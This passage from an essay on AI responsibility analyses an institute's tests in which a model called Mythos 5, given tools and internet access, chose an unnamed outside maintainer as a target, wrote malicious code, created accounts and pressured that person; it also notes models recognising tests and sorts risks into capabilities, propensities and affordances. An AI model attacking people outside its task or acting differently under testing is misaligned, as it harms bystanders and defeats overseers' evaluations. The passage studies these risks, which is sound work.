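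The July test shows where this way of speaking stops working. The institute started the run, paid for it and supplied the internet access, but it didn't use Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer the way a person uses a calculator to add. It had asked for data from a simulated network, and the model chose a target that nobody had mentioned. An action is the user's own only to the extent that the user directed it. The institute can still bear some responsibility for the attack, as it has acknowledged, just as someone who leaves a gate open may be responsible for what the dog does.

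### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Regulators need separate terms for a model's capabilities and its access to tools. In July 2025 the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code divides the sources of serious risk into capabilities, propensities and a third group that includes *affordances*. These are features of the model's situation, such as its access to tools and computing power, how its developer releases it and how closely people oversee it.

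Under the code, the ability to use tools is a capability and access to tools is an affordance. GPT-6.2 Astra has the ability wherever its weights are, but it has access only when someone connects it to tools.

Applied to the institute's two reports, the categories look like this:

| | Zero Energy | The test in July |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | finding and using a new way into a hardened network | writing malicious code, creating accounts and pressuring a maintainer |
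| Propensity | hardly measured, because the task was to break in | attacking outsiders whom nobody had named as targets |
| Affordances | tools, an accidental foothold, no internet | tools and the open internet |

The safeguards don't fit neatly into one row, because training a model to refuse changes its propensity, while a filter on its replies changes only what the model can bring about. When the institute says it disabled a model's safeguards, it may have disabled both kinds.

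The distinction is useful mainly because each category needs a different remedy. The institute could protect strangers from Mythos 5 almost immediately by removing its internet access, without changing the model. Changing the model's propensity requires more training and then testing whether it worked, which is difficult when models can recognise a test. Capabilities are the hardest to remove, particularly once anyone can download the weights.

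GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0% on the 100 scenarios, but that doesn't show they are equally safe. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies, or GPT-5.5 itself with an easier route to the target, might not have stopped.
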